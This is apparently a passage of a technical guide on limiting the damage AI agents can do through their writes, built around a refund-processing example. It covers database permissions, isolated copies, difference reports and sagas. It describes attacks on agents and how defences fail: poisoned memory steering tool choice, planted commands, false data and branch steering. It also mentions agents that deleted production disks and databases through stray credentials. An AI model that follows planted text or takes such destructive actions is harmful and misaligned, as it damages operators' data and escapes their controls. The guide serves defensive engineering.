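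Poisoned records can also change which tool an agent chooses. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added three misleading records to a memory with 300 ordinary ones. In the worst case among ten models, the agent then chose a hazardous tool over a safe one 85.9% of the time, for example shutting down a server instead of inspecting the logs. This result assumes the attacker knows how the memory system rewrites what it stores.

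### Spread through shared records

An agent that acts on a poisoned record often records what it did, and the new record can repeat the false information. Yang and colleagues traced such copies in all five memory systems. Depending on the system, copies appeared in 18–40% of the later sessions that retrieved any poisoned material, usually together with the original. With the revised attack text, the range was 37–63%. Deleting only the original record can therefore leave copies that later sessions still retrieve.

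Other agents can pick up the copies. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term data, explains that corruption can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because each agent trusts the store. In the refund company, one agent might copy a false account number from an e-mail into a customer record, a second might use it for a payment, and a third might include the payment in a report. The second and third would both be reading from the company's own systems. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same kind of chain, in which one agent extracts a wrong customer number and the next assumes it is valid. Their list of threats, which they drew up with the help of a language model and expert review, does not measure how often this happens.

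Agents can still pass on harmful goals when their memory is turned off. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their dedicated memory. Some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files.

### Separating instructions from data

The simplest defences rely on the model to tell instructions from data. Developers train it to prioritise the operator's text, or they add a detector that scans incoming text. Neither method is designed to find false data. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 false-data attacks. A second model, which checked whether each action fitted the user's request, did not flag 94 of the 108 because the actions did fit the request.

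CaMeL, a design from 2025, puts the separation into the software around the models. In the refund task it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the e-mails. It writes a short program: read each complaint, find the invoice, check for a double charge, refund $25.
2. A second model reads the e-mails and extracts values such as an invoice number. It cannot call any tools.
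3. The runtime attaches a label to each value that records where it came from, and carries the label along when the program uses the value.
4. Before a sensitive write, the runtime compares the labels with a policy. The policy might forbid a payment to any account number that came from an e-mail.

Steps 1 and 2 stop the 12,000-row update, because an e-mail cannot add a command to the program. Steps 3 and 4 also prevent untrusted text from justifying a sensitive write. *CARI* lists two other systems that use such labels, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity.

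The separation can fail if the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policies switched off, one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which gave the attacker control again.

The next table shows Choi and colleagues' measurements with GPT-5.2. The last column gives the share of 96 ordinary tasks that the agent completed without an attack.

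| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model training only | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on field names, which an attacker cannot guess | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

With full protection, the number of tasks the agent completed fell from about 83 to 35. Strict tracking has this effect because it follows influence as well as copied values. If an e-mailed complaint leads the agent to check an invoice, everything that depends on that decision counts as influenced by the e-mail, even when the amount comes from the company's own database. A refund service that applied this rule to every payment would block many legitimate refunds.

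Attacks still succeeded under CaMeL's looser settings. The success rate was 25.0% without policies and 23.1% with policies but without strict tracking, the latter partly because a programming error caused some values to lose their labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* also found that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but completed far fewer tasks. It reports near-perfect security without that loss for a system called RANDORI. The trade-off between security and task completion may therefore depend on the design, and operators can measure it on their own tasks before accepting or rejecting this kind of defence.

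A runtime can guard against stored poisoning by checking what the agent proposes to save. Li and colleagues tested a monitor that inspected tool results and blocked unsafe updates to memory and skills. Across four models, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.8% to 16.4%.

### The false value that still gets through

Fixing the agent's program in advance limits which actions it can take, but the data still determine what those actions do. In the refund task, the second model might extract the wrong invoice number from a manipulated e-mail. The program would then run as planned and mark the wrong invoice as refunded. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally that even an agent that ignores outside instructions can receive false data through the arguments of its tools.

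False data can also affect which planned action an agent takes. If the program refunds a customer when the complaint is valid and rejects the complaint otherwise, an e-mail can affect which happens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents. It acknowledges that branch steering remains possible and guarantees only that untrusted data cannot add new paths to the plan.

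An agent can close some of this gap by relying less on e-mails. It can open a case because of a complaint but take the invoice number, amount and payment account from company records. A database query can find invoices with two $25 charges without information from the customer. But the records must also be reliable, and a notes field may contain text that an agent copied from an e-mail. The label "from an e-mail" has to stay with the text when an agent saves it, so that a check at commit can still trace a value's source.

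An operator can test a defence on a copy of the system by planting harmless false values, such as the number of a dummy invoice, in complaints and searching the resulting writes for them. The test also needs later requests in new sessions, because an attack that fails at first can succeed then. Among cases where Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a false fact in memory, the attack success rate rose from 60.7% to 94.3% when Li and colleagues gave the failed attacks another chance in a new session. The operator can also run the same jobs without planted text to count the legitimate refunds the defence blocks.

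## Listing the agent's writes and limiting them

An agent can damage only what it can write to, whether it makes a mistake or follows planted instructions. An operator can therefore reduce the risk before the agent starts by listing every write its tools and logins allow and blocking those the job doesn't need.

### Making the inventory

The list has to cover what the tools permit, not only what the operator intends. The PocketOS agent deleted a disk with a token that its task did not involve, so the inventory also includes any login the agent could find in the files it can read. For each tool, the operator answers six questions:

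1. What can it change? The answer should describe the worst call the tool accepts. A tool that runs any SQL command can alter every table its login can write to, even if the agent has only used it to look up invoices.
2. Whose data is it? The owner can often recognise a wrong value that an outsider would miss.
3. Can someone undo the change, and how? A change of status is easy to reverse only if someone has saved the old status.
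4. When do outsiders see it? A correction an hour later does not help someone who has already used the wrong figure.
5. Is a repeat harmless? In other words, is the write idempotent?
6. How can a program read the result back? It should query the system that holds the data, since the tool's own reply may be wrong.

Some tools that appear only to read also write. Opening an e-mail usually marks it as read, so a clerk who works through unread complaints could miss the 40 that the agent has opened.

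### Atomix's effect classes

The answers help determine when a write should take effect. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a prototype runtime that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that names the data a call touches and assigns the call to an effect class:

- Reversible: the call runs immediately, and the runtime compensates for it if the transaction fails. Examples are file edits and database writes. A refundable booking also belongs here, although cancelling it may cost money.
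- Bufferable: the runtime keeps the change private and applies it at commit. This suits local files and data in memory.
- Irreversible and held back: the runtime does not make the call until commit. Examples are e-mails, money transfers and physical actions.
- Idempotent with a known outcome: the service recognises repeats by their idempotency key, as some payment services do. The call runs immediately and needs no purpose-built compensation.

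In the researchers' holiday-booking example, the flight, hotel and car reservations run immediately and return real confirmations, while the e-mail to the traveller is held in a queue. But the agent receives only a notice that a held call is queued, so it cannot use the call's result, such as a payment reference, in its next step.

The refund task contains these writes:

| Write (owner of the data) | Can someone undo it? | When others see it | Is a repeat harmless? | How to read it back | Class |
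|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark a complaint as read (customer service) | Yes | Immediately | Yes | Check the message's status | Reversible |
| Mark an invoice as refunded (billing) | Yes, with the old status | Immediately | Yes | Query the invoice | Reversible |
| Add a line to the refund ledger (finance) | Yes, with an offsetting line | Immediately | No | Count the lines for that invoice | Reversible |
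| Update the spreadsheet (finance) | Yes, from an earlier version | When the runtime saves its copy to the shared folder | Yes for setting a cell, no for adding a row | Reopen the shared file | Bufferable |
| Pay $25 (company and customer) | Only if the company can recover the money | When the money arrives | Only with an idempotency key | Ask the payment service | Irreversible |
| Send the confirmation (customer) | No | On delivery | No | Check the sent messages | Irreversible |

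The runtime can buffer writes to the spreadsheet only if it works on a private copy. If the agent edits the live file, the write can at best be undone afterwards.

The payment could also go in the fourth class if the service accepts idempotency keys, but it would then run immediately. Holding the payment back lets the company check the recipient first, so the irreversible class is safer here.

### What a wrong class causes

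Suppose the operator classifies the confirmation e-mail as reversible because the agent can send a correction. The runtime then sends the e-mail immediately. If the payment then fails, the customer has already been told that the money is on its way.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this kind of error with 500 e-mails that should not have gone out because their transactions failed. The runtime sent 300 of them with the wrong class and none with the correct one. With the correct class, it still delivered all 500 valid e-mails in a parallel test.

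The 60% figure comes from 100 trials of each of five causes of failure. The wrongly classified e-mail went out every time when the cause was a timeout, a stale read or an abandoned alternative plan, and never when a tool failed or a final check rejected the transaction. How often the error does harm therefore depends on which failures occur, so the 60% is not an estimate for ordinary work.

A separate test covered other mistakes in the adapters, with 200 trials for each:

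| Mistake in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Wrong effect class | 17 irreversible effects went out |
| No compensation defined | 35 irreversible effects went out, with an alert |
| Too little data listed as affected | 66 violations of the data's rules |
| Too much data listed as affected | No harmful effects |

When an operator is unsure, it is safer to list more data and treat the write as irreversible, because listing too much only makes other work wait.

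### Annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Tools may come with labels that seem to provide some of the information the inventory needs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A server program offers the tools, and a client in the agent's runtime calls them. The server can attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project listed four annotations and the value a client should assume when each is missing. The last column gives accurate values for a tool that sends e-mail.

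| Annotation | Meaning when true | If missing | E-mail tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | It may make destructive changes, not just additions | True | False |
| `idempotentHint` | A client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | False | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties or systems | True | True |

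By default, a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that can destroy data. The Model Context Protocol documentation for C# developers gives the same default for the destructive hint. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the specification's 28 July revision, lists no default values, so developers should check the schema for the version they use.

The July revision requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and delete files with it. While the project was designing the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

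Even accurate annotations don't show which writes are irreversible, because none corresponds to Atomix's irreversible class. The operator has to add that information to the inventory. Sending an e-mail, for example, only adds a message, so "not destructive" is accurate, but nobody can take the message back. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would send the e-mail without asking, and could do the same with a payment.

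An annotation also applies to a whole tool, not to a single call. A tool that accepts any SQL command needs the label "destructive" because it can delete a table, so a client that follows the label would ask for confirmation even before a harmless search. The labels are more useful when there are separate tools for searching and changing invoices.

In March, many servers still had no annotations, and clients differed in how strictly they followed the defaults. The project recommends using the annotations for prompts and warnings, and relying on sandboxes or network controls for guarantees.

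### Ways to limit writes

Limits are most reliable when software enforces them regardless of what the model generates. These limits differ in what they still allow and how much useful work they prevent.

| Limit | What can still go wrong | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logins for test and production | Staff can move a faulty change into production | The agent cannot investigate faults that occur only in live data |
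| Database roles | The agent can write wrong values wherever it has permission | Someone must change the permissions when the job changes |
| Row-level rules | The list of permitted rows may be wrong | Cases missing from the list go to staff, and other programs need rules too |
| Narrow tools | The agent can choose the wrong record or make too many calls | Developers must build each tool, and unusual cases go to staff |
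| Soft deletion | The agent can still overwrite values | Storage grows, and every query must leave out deleted records |
| Deletion protection | The agent may delete the contents of a protected database | Legitimate removal takes an extra step |
| Separate backups | The damage still happens, and changes since the last copy may be lost | The company pays for extra storage and must secure a second copy |

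A separate development login that reached only a development database would have prevented the SaaStr deletion. The separation fails if the agent can read a file containing a production password, or if one token works for both development and production. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, also recommends separating the routes for reading and writing. It cites GitHub's set-up for agents, in which the MCP server is read-only and a separate job with its own permissions makes the writes.

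### Limits inside the database

A database role is a login with a defined set of permissions. In PostgreSQL, the refund company could let the agent read invoices and change only their status:

```
GRANT SELECT ON invoices TO refund_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON invoices TO refund_agent;
```

The agent can then no longer delete an invoice or change an amount. But the planted command that marks all 12,000 invoices as paid would still work, because it changes only the status. A row-level rule, which PostgreSQL calls a policy, can block it:

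```
CREATE POLICY approved_only ON invoices
  FOR UPDATE TO refund_agent
  USING (invoice_id IN (SELECT invoice_id FROM approved_refunds))
  WITH CHECK (status = 'refunded');
```

The `USING` line restricts updates to invoices on an approved list, and the last line permits only one new status. The planted command now fails. The mistaken command for customer 3117, which would have marked six invoices as refunded, changes only the one with the double charge.

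The company also has to turn on row-level security for the table and add a policy that lets the agent read the invoices. Other logins then can't access any rows without their own policy, so the staff's programs may need policies too. Because the table's owner normally bypasses these rules, the agent must not use the owner's login.

The rule depends on the quality of the approved list. A company program could compile the list from the billing records, and the agent should not have permission to change it. If the program misses a double charge that a customer describes in an e-mail, the agent can't correct the charge but can pass the case to a clerk.

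### Narrow tools and a gateway

A developer can replace the agent's SQL access with a tool called `refund_invoice` that accepts only an invoice number. The tool looks up the amount and the payment account in the company's records, so the agent can't pass it a false account number from an e-mail. If the tool works through the company's billing application, the agent is also subject to that application's rules, which SQL access can bypass.

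The agent can still choose the wrong invoice, and it can call the tool thousands of times. A limit of 40 refunds per run would cap the loss at $1,000 if each refund is $25.

A gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, can enforce some of these limits. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes one that runs on a separate machine, so the agent can neither read nor change its policy. The policy states who may use each tool and limits file paths, web addresses, recipients, the size of writes and the number of calls. By default, the gateway refuses any tool the policy omits. It can also keep the passwords for outside services and add them to a request only after approving it, so the agent has no long-lived token to misuse.

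In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that agents made on an attacker's behalf. It also blocked one legitimate first-time payment. Seven calls are a small sample, and Kodathala was testing his own system.

In his tests with two agent runtimes that kept their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, so the call never reached the gateway. An agent can bypass a narrow refund tool just as easily if it also has a shell and can find the database password. The operator has to disable the wider tool or remove its access, and the agent can then no longer do the legitimate work that depended on it.

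Kodathala also acknowledges that a gateway cannot stop a destructive action that the user has permission to take, or a series of calls that are each permitted but together cause harm.

### Deletion and backups

With soft deletion, a program marks a record as deleted and hides it, and a separate job erases it after a waiting period. This gives staff time to notice a mistake. The agent's login must not have permission to erase records directly or run the erasing job. Soft deletion needs exceptions, for example when the law requires a company to erase personal data promptly.

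Many cloud providers offer deletion protection, a setting that makes the provider refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off. It could have stopped the `destroy` command at DataTalks.Club, as long as neither the agent's login nor the Terraform configuration could turn it off. Deletion protection usually covers only the database as a whole, so a login with enough permissions can still delete every row inside. The agent's permissions therefore need limits too.

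Backups should be kept in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot reach, unlike the snapshots that DataTalks.Club lost with its database. One safer option is to have the backup system collect the copies with its own read-only login. The main system then needs no password for the backup account, and deleting the original does not affect the copies. Staff also have to practise restoring from them.

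### Testing the limits

The operator should test these limits with a script that uses the agent's own credentials. If the operator instead asks the agent to delete a table and the model declines, the login may still have permission to do it. The script needs dummy data on a copy of the production set-up, because a missing limit means that the forbidden write will succeed. It makes these attempts:

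1. Connect to the dummy production database with the test login.
2. Mark every invoice as paid, change one amount and delete one invoice.
3. Add an invoice to the approved list.
4. Delete the protected database, then switch off the protection and try again.
5. List, change and delete the backups.
6. Repeat the forbidden writes through each built-in tool, and with every password or token in files the agent can read.

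After each attempt, the operator checks the data through a separate login, because part of the change may have gone through even if the attempt returned an error. The operator repeats the test whenever someone adds a tool or changes a permission.

The script also has to attempt the 40 correct refunds, because a login that can do nothing would pass all six checks. Any correct refund that fails is a drawback of the limits. If staff can't handle those cases by hand, the operator should widen the specific limit that blocked them and run the whole test again.

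## Letting the agent work on an isolated copy

An agent that processes refunds needs permission to change invoices, so it can make a wrong change even when its access is tightly limited. The operator can reduce that risk by having the agent work on an isolated copy of the files or data. Other people and programs don't see the agent's changes until someone accepts them. If the run goes wrong, the operator discards the copy and the original is unchanged.

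### Copy-on-write

Copying a large folder or database in full takes time and storage, even though the agent may change only a tiny part of it. Copy-on-write systems avoid most of this copying by duplicating an item only when the agent first changes it. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays*, the documentation for a file system designed for agents, describes a read-only base layer that holds the original files and a delta layer that receives the writes. The two layers appear to the agent as one ordinary folder.

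Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe a Linux file system of this kind called BranchFS. In the refund task, it would handle the finance folder like this:

- Reading: the agent opens the customer list. BranchFS looks in the private layer, finds nothing there and returns the original.
- Writing: the agent edits the refund spreadsheet. BranchFS copies the whole file into the private layer and makes the change there. Later reads return the private version.
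- Deleting: the agent deletes an old list. BranchFS places a marker, or tombstone, in the private layer. Without the marker, the next read would fall through to the original and the file would seem to reappear.
- Accepting: BranchFS carries out the deletions on the original and then copies the changed files across. If the operator rejects the work, BranchFS deletes the private layer.

*Sandlock* (2026), a tool for confining agents' programs, can also keep a program's changes after the program ends, so a reviewer can look at them the next day.

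### Copies of files

Programmers often use Git for this purpose. A Git branch is a separate line of saved versions, and a worktree is an extra folder in which the agent can work on one branch while the original folder stays on another. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that a worktree duplicates every file, even those the agent won't change, and that Git suits text better than large binary files. A worktree also doesn't stop the agent from writing to the original folder, so the operator still has to restrict the agent's permissions.

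A container is a packaged environment with its own files and processes. Writes stay inside it unless the operator connects it to a live folder on the host machine. Saving a container's state can be slow. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary tests in which saving 2 GB took 11.21 seconds with containers. The paper's own copy-on-write tool saved a file system in 66 milliseconds, regardless of its size.

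BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds to create a branch, whether the original held 100 files or 10,000. Accepting 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds. Reading was slower than on an ordinary file system, at 1,655 MB per second instead of 8,800, but an agent usually spends far longer waiting for the model than for the disk. A bigger drawback is that changing any part of a file copies the whole file, so changing one row in a 50 GB database stored as a single file would duplicate all 50 GB.

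According to *TClone* (2026), Linux's existing overlay file systems also take longer to find a file as more layers are added, and they don't let a user create one branch from another.

### Copies of databases

A database with built-in branching can copy less data. Neon, a hosting service for PostgreSQL, stores each branch's writes as changes from its parent. Neon's *Branching* states that creating a branch puts no extra load on the live database. The storage cost depends mainly on how much the branch changes. In Neon's worked example, a 50 GB database with ten branches, each with 200 MB of writes, uses 52 GB and costs about $18.20 a month. The original and ten full copies would take 550 GB.

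Dolt, a database with Git-style version control, stores its tables in a tree, and all branches share the parts that haven't changed. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared Dolt with Neon and several other systems. Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching to one, partly because it starts separate computing resources for each branch. However, Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

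Storage also varied with the type of change. In a workload that added table columns and filled them with data, Neon used 4.0 GB and Dolt 93.1 MB. The researchers treat Neon's figures only as rough orders of magnitude, because Neon reported storage use with a delay and the two systems had not completed the same number of steps.

No system finished all five of the test's workloads within two hours, but these involved up to 1,000 branches. The refund task needs only one branch, so an operator can give more weight to how easily a system compares and merges them. Of the systems tested, only Dolt offered comparing and merging as full features. PostgreSQL 18 can also clone a database by copy-on-write, but it needs a suitable file system, and everyone has to disconnect from the original while it makes the clone.

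### Cordon's shadow file system

*Cordon* includes a file system that doesn't depend on special support from the disk and runs on both macOS and Linux. It handles a command from the agent in five steps:

1. Cordon copies the real working folder to a temporary directory and adds the changes the agent has already made during the task and session.
2. The command runs in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. It can read the system files it needs but write only to the temporary directory. Network access is off by default, and a tool that needs it goes through a local proxy with a list of permitted hosts.
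3. When the command ends, Cordon lists every path the command created, modified or deleted, along with any changed permissions. It matches these paths to their locations in the real folder and places the new contents in a staging directory.
4. Cordon records the changes in a manifest, a text file that links each real path to a staged file or a deletion marker.
5. At commit, Cordon checks that the staged files still match the manifest. It then promotes the changes, which means that it copies the staged files into the real folder and carries out the deletions.

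A simplified manifest for the refund task might look like this:

```
{
  "/finance/refunds.xlsx":  "staged/refunds.xlsx",
  "/finance/old_list.csv":  "DELETED"
}
```

Each turn of the agent's work has its own manifest. Cordon reconstructs the current view by replaying the manifests in order, so a file that the agent edits in one turn and deletes in a later one is absent from the view.

The copying in step 1 makes this design portable but slow to start. Even a command that changes one line in a folder of 10,000 files can't run until the copy finishes, and larger folders take longer. To shorten the wait, Cordon leaves out directories that change often, such as `.git` (the version history) and `node_modules` (downloaded program libraries). An operator should check whether the agent's commands need those directories and whether changes there appear in the manifest.

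### The difference report for the refund task

For the invoices, the company creates a database branch and gives the agent a login that reaches only that branch. The agent marks the invoices as refunded and adds the ledger lines there, but it has not paid anyone yet.

A reviewer then compares the branch with the version it started from. In Dolt, this query counts the changed invoices:

```
SELECT diff_type, COUNT(*)
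FROM DOLT_DIFF('before_run', 'refund_run', 'invoices')
GROUP BY diff_type;
```

As DoltHub's *Dolt SQL Functions* explains, `DOLT_DIFF` returns an entry for each changed row, with the old values, the new values and the type of change. The reviewer expects exactly 40 modified invoices. Suppose a faulty run includes the earlier command that marked all six of customer 3117's invoices as refunded:

| Difference from the starting version | Correct run | Faulty run |
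|---|---|---|
| Invoices modified | 40 | 45 |
| Invoices added or removed | 0 | 0 |
| Ledger lines added | 40 | 40 |
| Invoices unchanged | 11,960 | 11,955 |

The extra five invoices are a reason to look at the individual rows. For customer 3117, the faulty run's report contains these entries, to which the reviewer has added the last column from the billing records:

| Invoice | Old status | New status | Double charge? |
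|---|---|---|---|
| 8810 | paid | refunded | No |
| 8954 | paid | refunded | No |
| 9127 | paid | refunded | No |
| 9302 | paid | refunded | Yes |
| 9488 | paid | refunded | No |
| 9671 | paid | refunded | No |

In the correct run, only invoice 9302 appears. DoltHub similarly recommends looking more closely at a data import if it should only add rows but the summary also lists modifications.

A correct total isn't enough, because the agent could miss one double charge and refund a different invoice by mistake. The reviewer therefore also compares, by invoice number, the invoices that changed with those that should have changed according to a separate query of the billing records. The run is correct only if the two sets match. An invoice that changed but shouldn't have is a wrong refund, and one that should have changed but didn't is a missed refund. The reviewer also checks that no column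 other than the status has changed.

On a system without built-in comparison, such as Neon, the company can export both versions of the table and compare them by invoice number. It can then apply the approved changes to the live database with a script that lists the 40 invoices. Rerunning the agent's original commands would be riskier, because they might match different rows by then.

### How writes escape from a copy

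An open connection can let an agent working on a copy change the original data. Suppose the agent runs a Python program that is connected to the invoice database. Ang and colleagues explain that if the operator copies only the program, the copy stays connected to the same database and its trial updates take effect there. If the operator copies only the database, the program may keep using outdated information about the tables. The operator has to copy both together or restart the program with a connection to the copied database.

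Production passwords can cause the same problem, because they may be in the configuration files copied with the folder. The operator should replace them with passwords for the branch and block the network route to production.

An agent working on an isolated copy can also reach live files through links. In BranchFS, a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) still leads to the live file if its target is a full path outside the branch. The deletion of 48,218 live files described earlier reportedly happened in a similar way, through junctions in a test copy.

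Discarding a copy doesn't undo a payment either. Wang and Zheng suggest delaying external actions until commit, which BranchFS does not yet do. Ang and colleagues mention replaying a service's earlier responses or simulating the service. The refund agent could use a test account with the payment service during the trial, though this may not reveal that a real customer's bank account has closed.

Even a fully isolated copy can expose personal data. A Neon branch contains all of its parent's data by default, including customers' names and addresses. Neon also offers branches with the table structure but no rows, which suit testing a new table design, but an agent can't find double charges in an empty table. For the refund task, the company can restrict who reads the branch and set an expiry date, since the branch may otherwise retain a customer's details after staff have deleted them from the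 live database.

### When the original changes in the meantime

A branch contains the data as it stood when the branch was created. While the agent works, customers pay invoices and clerks edit the spreadsheet. Replacing the whole spreadsheet with the agent's version would then erase the clerks' edits (a lost update).

BranchFS prevents such conflicts by making the original read-only while branches exist. That may be acceptable for a project folder, but a company can't stop changing its billing database for an hour. Before accepting the branch, a program therefore has to check that each affected invoice still has the values the agent started from. These conflicts are more frequent when several agents work at the same time.

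Changes can conflict even when they affect different rows. Suppose the agent marks a $25 invoice as refunded in its branch while a clerk handles the same complaint by adding a $25 credit to the customer's account in the live database. The changes are in different tables, so a merge combines them without an error. Once the agent's refund is paid, the customer has received $50.

Code has the same problem when one branch renames a function and another adds a call to the old name. The branches merge without a conflict, but the program fails. The company can catch some of these errors by merging into a second isolated copy first and running its checks there. For example, it could search for customers who have both a refund and a credit for the same charge.

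### Checkpoints in coding tools

Many coding tools offer checkpoints, which let a user return to an earlier version of the files. With checkpoints, unlike with an isolated copy, the agent edits the live files directly, so other people or programs may use a faulty version before anyone restores the old one.

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt. Anthropic's documentation states that the tool keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. It lists several gaps:

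| Change | Does rewinding restore the old version? |
|---|---|
| Edits by Claude Code's file-editing tools | Yes, with the exceptions below |
| Changes to files by shell commands | No |
| Edits by subagents, which are helper agents | Usually not |
| Edits by the user or another session | Usually not, unless they affect the same files |
| Edits to symbolic or hard-linked files | No, and the tool shows a warning |

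A clean-up script run as a shell command could therefore delete thousands of files that rewinding would not restore. Anthropic's *file checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, adds that rewinding doesn't reverse creating, moving or deleting directories and doesn't cover remote files. It doesn't undo database changes either. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control such as Git for permanent history.

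Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes an experimental feature that saves snapshots of files in a separate, hidden Git repository for each session. Replit's checkpoints also cover the database. According to Neon, when a user previews a checkpoint, Replit creates a database branch from the time of the checkpoint and loads the matching version of the code. Neon typically keeps the necessary history for up to seven days.

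### Testing for leaks

Before the agent works with real data, an operator can test the isolation by trying to reach a dummy production system from the isolated copy. A script should make these attempts, as in the test of the write limits.

1. Record the contents, permissions and link targets of all the original files, including those that Git ignores. Record a checksum, a short value computed from the data, for each database table.
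2. Inside the copy, create, change and delete files, change a permission, and write through a link that leads outside.
3. Try to change the original files using their full paths. Try to change the dummy production database with every password in the copied files.
4. Send requests to a dummy payment service and a dummy mail server. Start a background process that writes another file a minute later.
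5. Discard the copy, wait for more than a minute, and compare the original with the record from step 1.

The original should be unchanged, and neither dummy service should have received a request. The comparison has to include untracked files and permissions, because in Cordon's rollback tests Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, and a more thorough Git clean-up still left a changed permission in place.

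The operator then makes a fresh copy, repeats the ordinary file changes from step 2, adds a few database changes and accepts the result. This time the original should differ from the record in exactly the ways the difference report lists. If the original contains any other change, a reviewer could approve a harmful write without seeing it.

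## Making a group of writes take effect together or not at all

An isolated copy lets the company discard bad changes to its own files and database, but the refund task also has steps outside the copy. For each customer, the agent has to mark the invoice, add a ledger line, pay $25 and send a confirmation. If a run stops between these steps, the company's records no longer match what it has paid. A transaction for the whole refund would have to cover all four steps, including the payment and the confirmation, which nobody can roll back.

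### Why a database transaction is not enough

The simplest approach is to open a database transaction when the agent starts and commit it when the agent finishes, but this can make other programs wait for minutes. PostgreSQL locks every row a transaction changes until that transaction ends, and no other program can change the row before then. If the model needs 20 seconds per customer, 40 refunds take over 13 minutes, and the first customer's invoice stays locked for nearly all of that time. Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix, the prototype runtime described earlier, with a single lock for the whole workflow. The single lock blocked every other agent for the roughly 700 milliseconds that each call to a small model took.

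The agent can hold locks for less time by working out its changes first and sending them in one transaction at the end. But it may not know at the start what it will need to change. Sun and colleagues note that agents generate their steps as they go and often use resources that don't support transactions.

The payment service and the mail server are also outside the database's control. Some systems support two-phase commit, in which each system first guarantees that it can commit and a coordinator then sends all of them the command to do so. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, ordinary web services and mail servers don't support this. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* adds that a lock shared between systems has high overhead, and that some network failures make it impossible to obtain.

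### Sagas and compensation

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, to avoid holding database resources for a long time. Other transactions can run between the steps of a saga. The database system guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions amend the partial execution.

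Suppose a saga consists of the steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and each step *T*ᵢ has a compensation *C*ᵢ. If the saga fails after step *k*, the system runs:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. For example, a line in the refund ledger refers to a refunded invoice, so the company offsets the line before resetting the invoice.

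Compensation is weaker than a rollback. Each step commits separately, so other people can use its result before the saga has finished. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that compensation doesn't undo later transactions that relied on the data. It leaves the database consistent, but the database may not be in the state it would have reached without the original transaction. If finance staff have already used a refund in their forecast, reversing the refund doesn't correct the forecast.

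*Why I hate the phrase “Long Running Transactions”…* (2004) argues that atomicity doesn't extend across independent services. It gives the example of a shipping company that orders more diesel after a chain of events involving a customer's trip. If the customer cancels the trip two weeks later, the company may still need the diesel.

A saga also needs a compensation for every step. In conventional software, a programmer can write the steps and their compensations together. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so someone has to prepare a compensation for each tool beforehand. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol's tool annotations don't directly declare the reverse action, who may carry it out, what it costs or how long it remains possible.

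### The outbox

No compensation can unsend an e-mail. An outbox avoids the problem by holding external actions until the company has committed the related changes. If the outbox is a table in the same database as the invoices, an ordinary transaction can cover both:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'refunded' WHERE invoice_id = 9302;
INSERT INTO refund_ledger (invoice_id, amount) VALUES (9302, 25);
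INSERT INTO outbox (action, invoice_id, amount) VALUES ('pay', 9302, 25);
INSERT INTO outbox (action, invoice_id) VALUES ('email', 9302);
COMMIT;
```

If any of these commands fails, the database discards all the changes, so a payment request can't exist without its ledger line. After the commit, a separate program called the sender reads the outbox and makes the payment. It sends the e-mail only after the payment service accepts the payment, and it marks each entry as done.

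For a short time, the invoice is marked "refunded" although the customer hasn't received the money. If that matters, the company can use the status "refund pending" until the payment goes through. The row-level rule shown earlier would then have to allow that status.

### The refund run fails at customer 23

Suppose the agent processes one customer at a time and pays before it updates the database. It has completed 22 refunds and has just paid customer 23 when the run crashes. The invoice and ledger don't show this payment, and the agent hasn't reached the other 17 customers. The result depends on the method:

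| Method | Paid out | Refunds in the database | Work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transaction | $575 | 22 | 18 customers, including one who already has the money |
| Saga for each customer, completing the missing steps | $575 | 23 | 17 customers |
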